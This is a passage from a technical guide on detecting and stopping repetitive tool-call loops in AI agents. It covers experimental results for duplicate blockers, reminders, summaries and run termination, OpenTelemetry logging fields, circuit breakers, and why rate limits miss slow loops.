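Chen and colleagues tested some of these on Qwen3-8B. Their blocker rejected duplicate calls and returned the earlier result with a warning. In the other tests, the harness intervened only after a detector flagged the run as stuck. It then sent the model a reminder, had the model criticise its own work (a method called Reflexion), or ended the run.

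| Response | Runs with a repeat | Tasks solved | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 |
| Reminder | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 | 23,200 |
| Reflexion | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 | 24,100 |
| Duplicate blocker | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 | 24,900 |
| End the run | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 | 21,600 |

The blocker's 46.7% includes calls that the harness refused. The figure is 5.7% if we count only calls that ran, so the blocker worked. But in 71.3% of tasks, the model still proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The model had to write every refused call in full, so blocking saved tool fees but no model tokens.

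The loop rate is a poor measure of the other responses, because a run counts as looping from its first repeat, before the harness has responded. The number of steps is a fairer measure, and neither the reminder nor Reflexion changed it much. Ending stuck runs cut the number of steps by about 13%, but the agent solved roughly ten fewer tasks out of 300, a difference that chance could explain. Still, the agent sometimes broke out of a loop by itself, so ending every stuck run will probably lose some successes.

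A developer in the *Gemini 2.5 Pro* thread reported a similar problem with a much larger model. The model had already set the quantity of a shopping-cart item to five, but it kept sending the same request. The tool returned a message that it didn't allow multiple calls with the same arguments, but the model tried again. OpenRouter therefore warns developers against blocking repeated calls without also setting a stopping point for the run.

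Removing the search tool and requiring an answer can work better, at least for questions the model can answer from memory or from what it has already found. A similar rule helped Claude Haiku 4.5 in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. Removing tools wouldn't help in CodeGym, where the agent needs them to do the task.

Developers can also change the conditions that sustain the loop. Duan and colleagues tested adapting the temperature to the risk of a loop and replacing the agent's history with a summary.

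| Model | Loop rate | With adaptive temperature | With a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Summaries reduced loops slightly less but preserved accuracy better in strong models. This seems to conflict with the DeLoop experiments, where summaries caused more loops and a higher temperature didn't help. Timing may explain part of the difference. The DeLoop harness summarised every long history, including those of agents that were working well, whereas a summary triggered by a warning mainly affects runs that are already going wrong. The two studies also used different models and tasks.

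OpenRouter can also give a stuck agent one turn with a stronger model before switching back. This may fail if the stronger model has to read the whole loop first. In Pipis and colleagues' experiments, a larger model that took over partway through a repetitive list continued it. Removing the repeated steps before the switch should help, although neither source tests this.

For the bridge agent, a reasonable sequence would start with a mild response:

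1. After step 3, the harness lists the queries so far and tells the model that they keep returning the same pages.
2. If five searches in a row produce no evidence, the harness removes the search tool and the option to start sub-agents.
3. It calls the model once more for a report on what it tried and what it couldn't find.

The agent would still make five searches, but the user would get an honest answer before the sub-agents started.

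### Recording and comparing runs

A detector reacts to one run at a time. To find out whether a new model or prompt has made loops more common, a developer needs comparable records of all runs. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It stores each operation as a *span*, with a start time, an end time and other details, and its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides a common format for these records. The table lists the fields most useful for finding loops.

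| What to record | Standard name | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Groups related calls, including those of sub-agents |
| Type of operation | `gen_ai.operation.name` | Separates tool calls, retrieval and calls to other agents |
| Arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | Reveals repeated and reworded queries |
| Result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Reveals exact repeats and new documents |

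Honeycomb, which makes monitoring software, requires the conversation ID on every span. A conversation can contain several runs, so the developer also needs an ID for each request. With token counts and prices, the developer can calculate what each run cost.

Tool results can be long or contain private information, so the harness can store a short fingerprint of each result instead of the full text, calculated so that identical results have identical fingerprints. Crush uses this method to find exact repeats. But fingerprints can't show that two searches had four of their five pages in common, so a search agent's log should also include document IDs.

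The standard names may still change. Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41, including a new retrieval span in 1.40. The project moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026, and Wang (2026) reports that the new repository had no official release by August 21. Developers should therefore record which version their logs use.

These records make it possible to calculate several measures for the bridge example:

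- **Searches per run:** 60, including those by sub-agents.
- **Share of exact repeats:** one of the lead agent's six searches, or 17%.
- **New documents per search:** an average of 4.3 for the lead agent. That looks healthy, but the individual counts were 5, 0, 1, 0, 10 and 10, and none of the documents was the audit.

Cost per completed task can reveal waste that the success rate doesn't show. Suppose 100 runs cost 10 cents each and 80 succeed, so each completed task costs 12.5 cents. If five of the failed runs get stuck and cost $4 each instead, the cost per completed task rises to about 37 cents, while the success rate stays at 80%.

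Averages react slowly to a few very long runs, so a developer also needs alerts for individual runs. One possible rule is to alert when a run makes more calls than 99% of last week's successful runs. The alert has to use the spans for individual calls, because programs normally send a span only when the operation ends, and the span for a whole run would arrive after the loop was over.

### Circuit breakers

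A *circuit breaker* halts the work automatically, so nobody has to be there to act on an alert. In ordinary server software, it usually counts errors. After too many, it blocks further requests for a while, then lets one through to test whether the service has recovered.

A circuit breaker that counts only failed calls misses many agent loops because, according to the documentation for *tool-loop-guard*, the repeated calls often succeed. A time limit on each call doesn't help either, since every call may finish quickly. A breaker for agents therefore has to count calls that make no progress, as OpenClaw's does.

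A second breaker can cover the whole system. For example, it could block new runs if more than 5% of runs in the past hour had tripped their own breakers. That many failures at once suggest a shared cause, such as a broken search service or a faulty update, which would probably affect new runs too.

### Loops too slow for a rate limit

Rate limits and billing alerts can miss a loop that wastes money slowly. A rate limit caps the number of calls in a short period, but one developer paid more than £400 for 83 Gemini calls in one day, an average of only one call every 17 minutes.

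Suppose an agent repeats a two-cent search every 20 seconds under a rate limit of 60 calls per minute. It uses 5% of the allowed rate, but makes 4,320 calls and spends $86.40 per day. If nothing else uses the account, a billing alert set at $1,600 would take more than 18 days to go off. A detector with a threshold of five identical calls would fire 80 seconds after the first call.

Billing alerts usually cover a whole account, where the cost of one stuck run can look like normal spending, especially if it arrives in small charges like Albergotti's. Counting calls and costs separately for each run makes a slow loop much easier to find. The count also has to continue after a pause. OpenRouter saves its count of repeats with the conversation, so the count doesn't restart when an agent resumes the next morning, provided the program that resumes it also turns on the detector.
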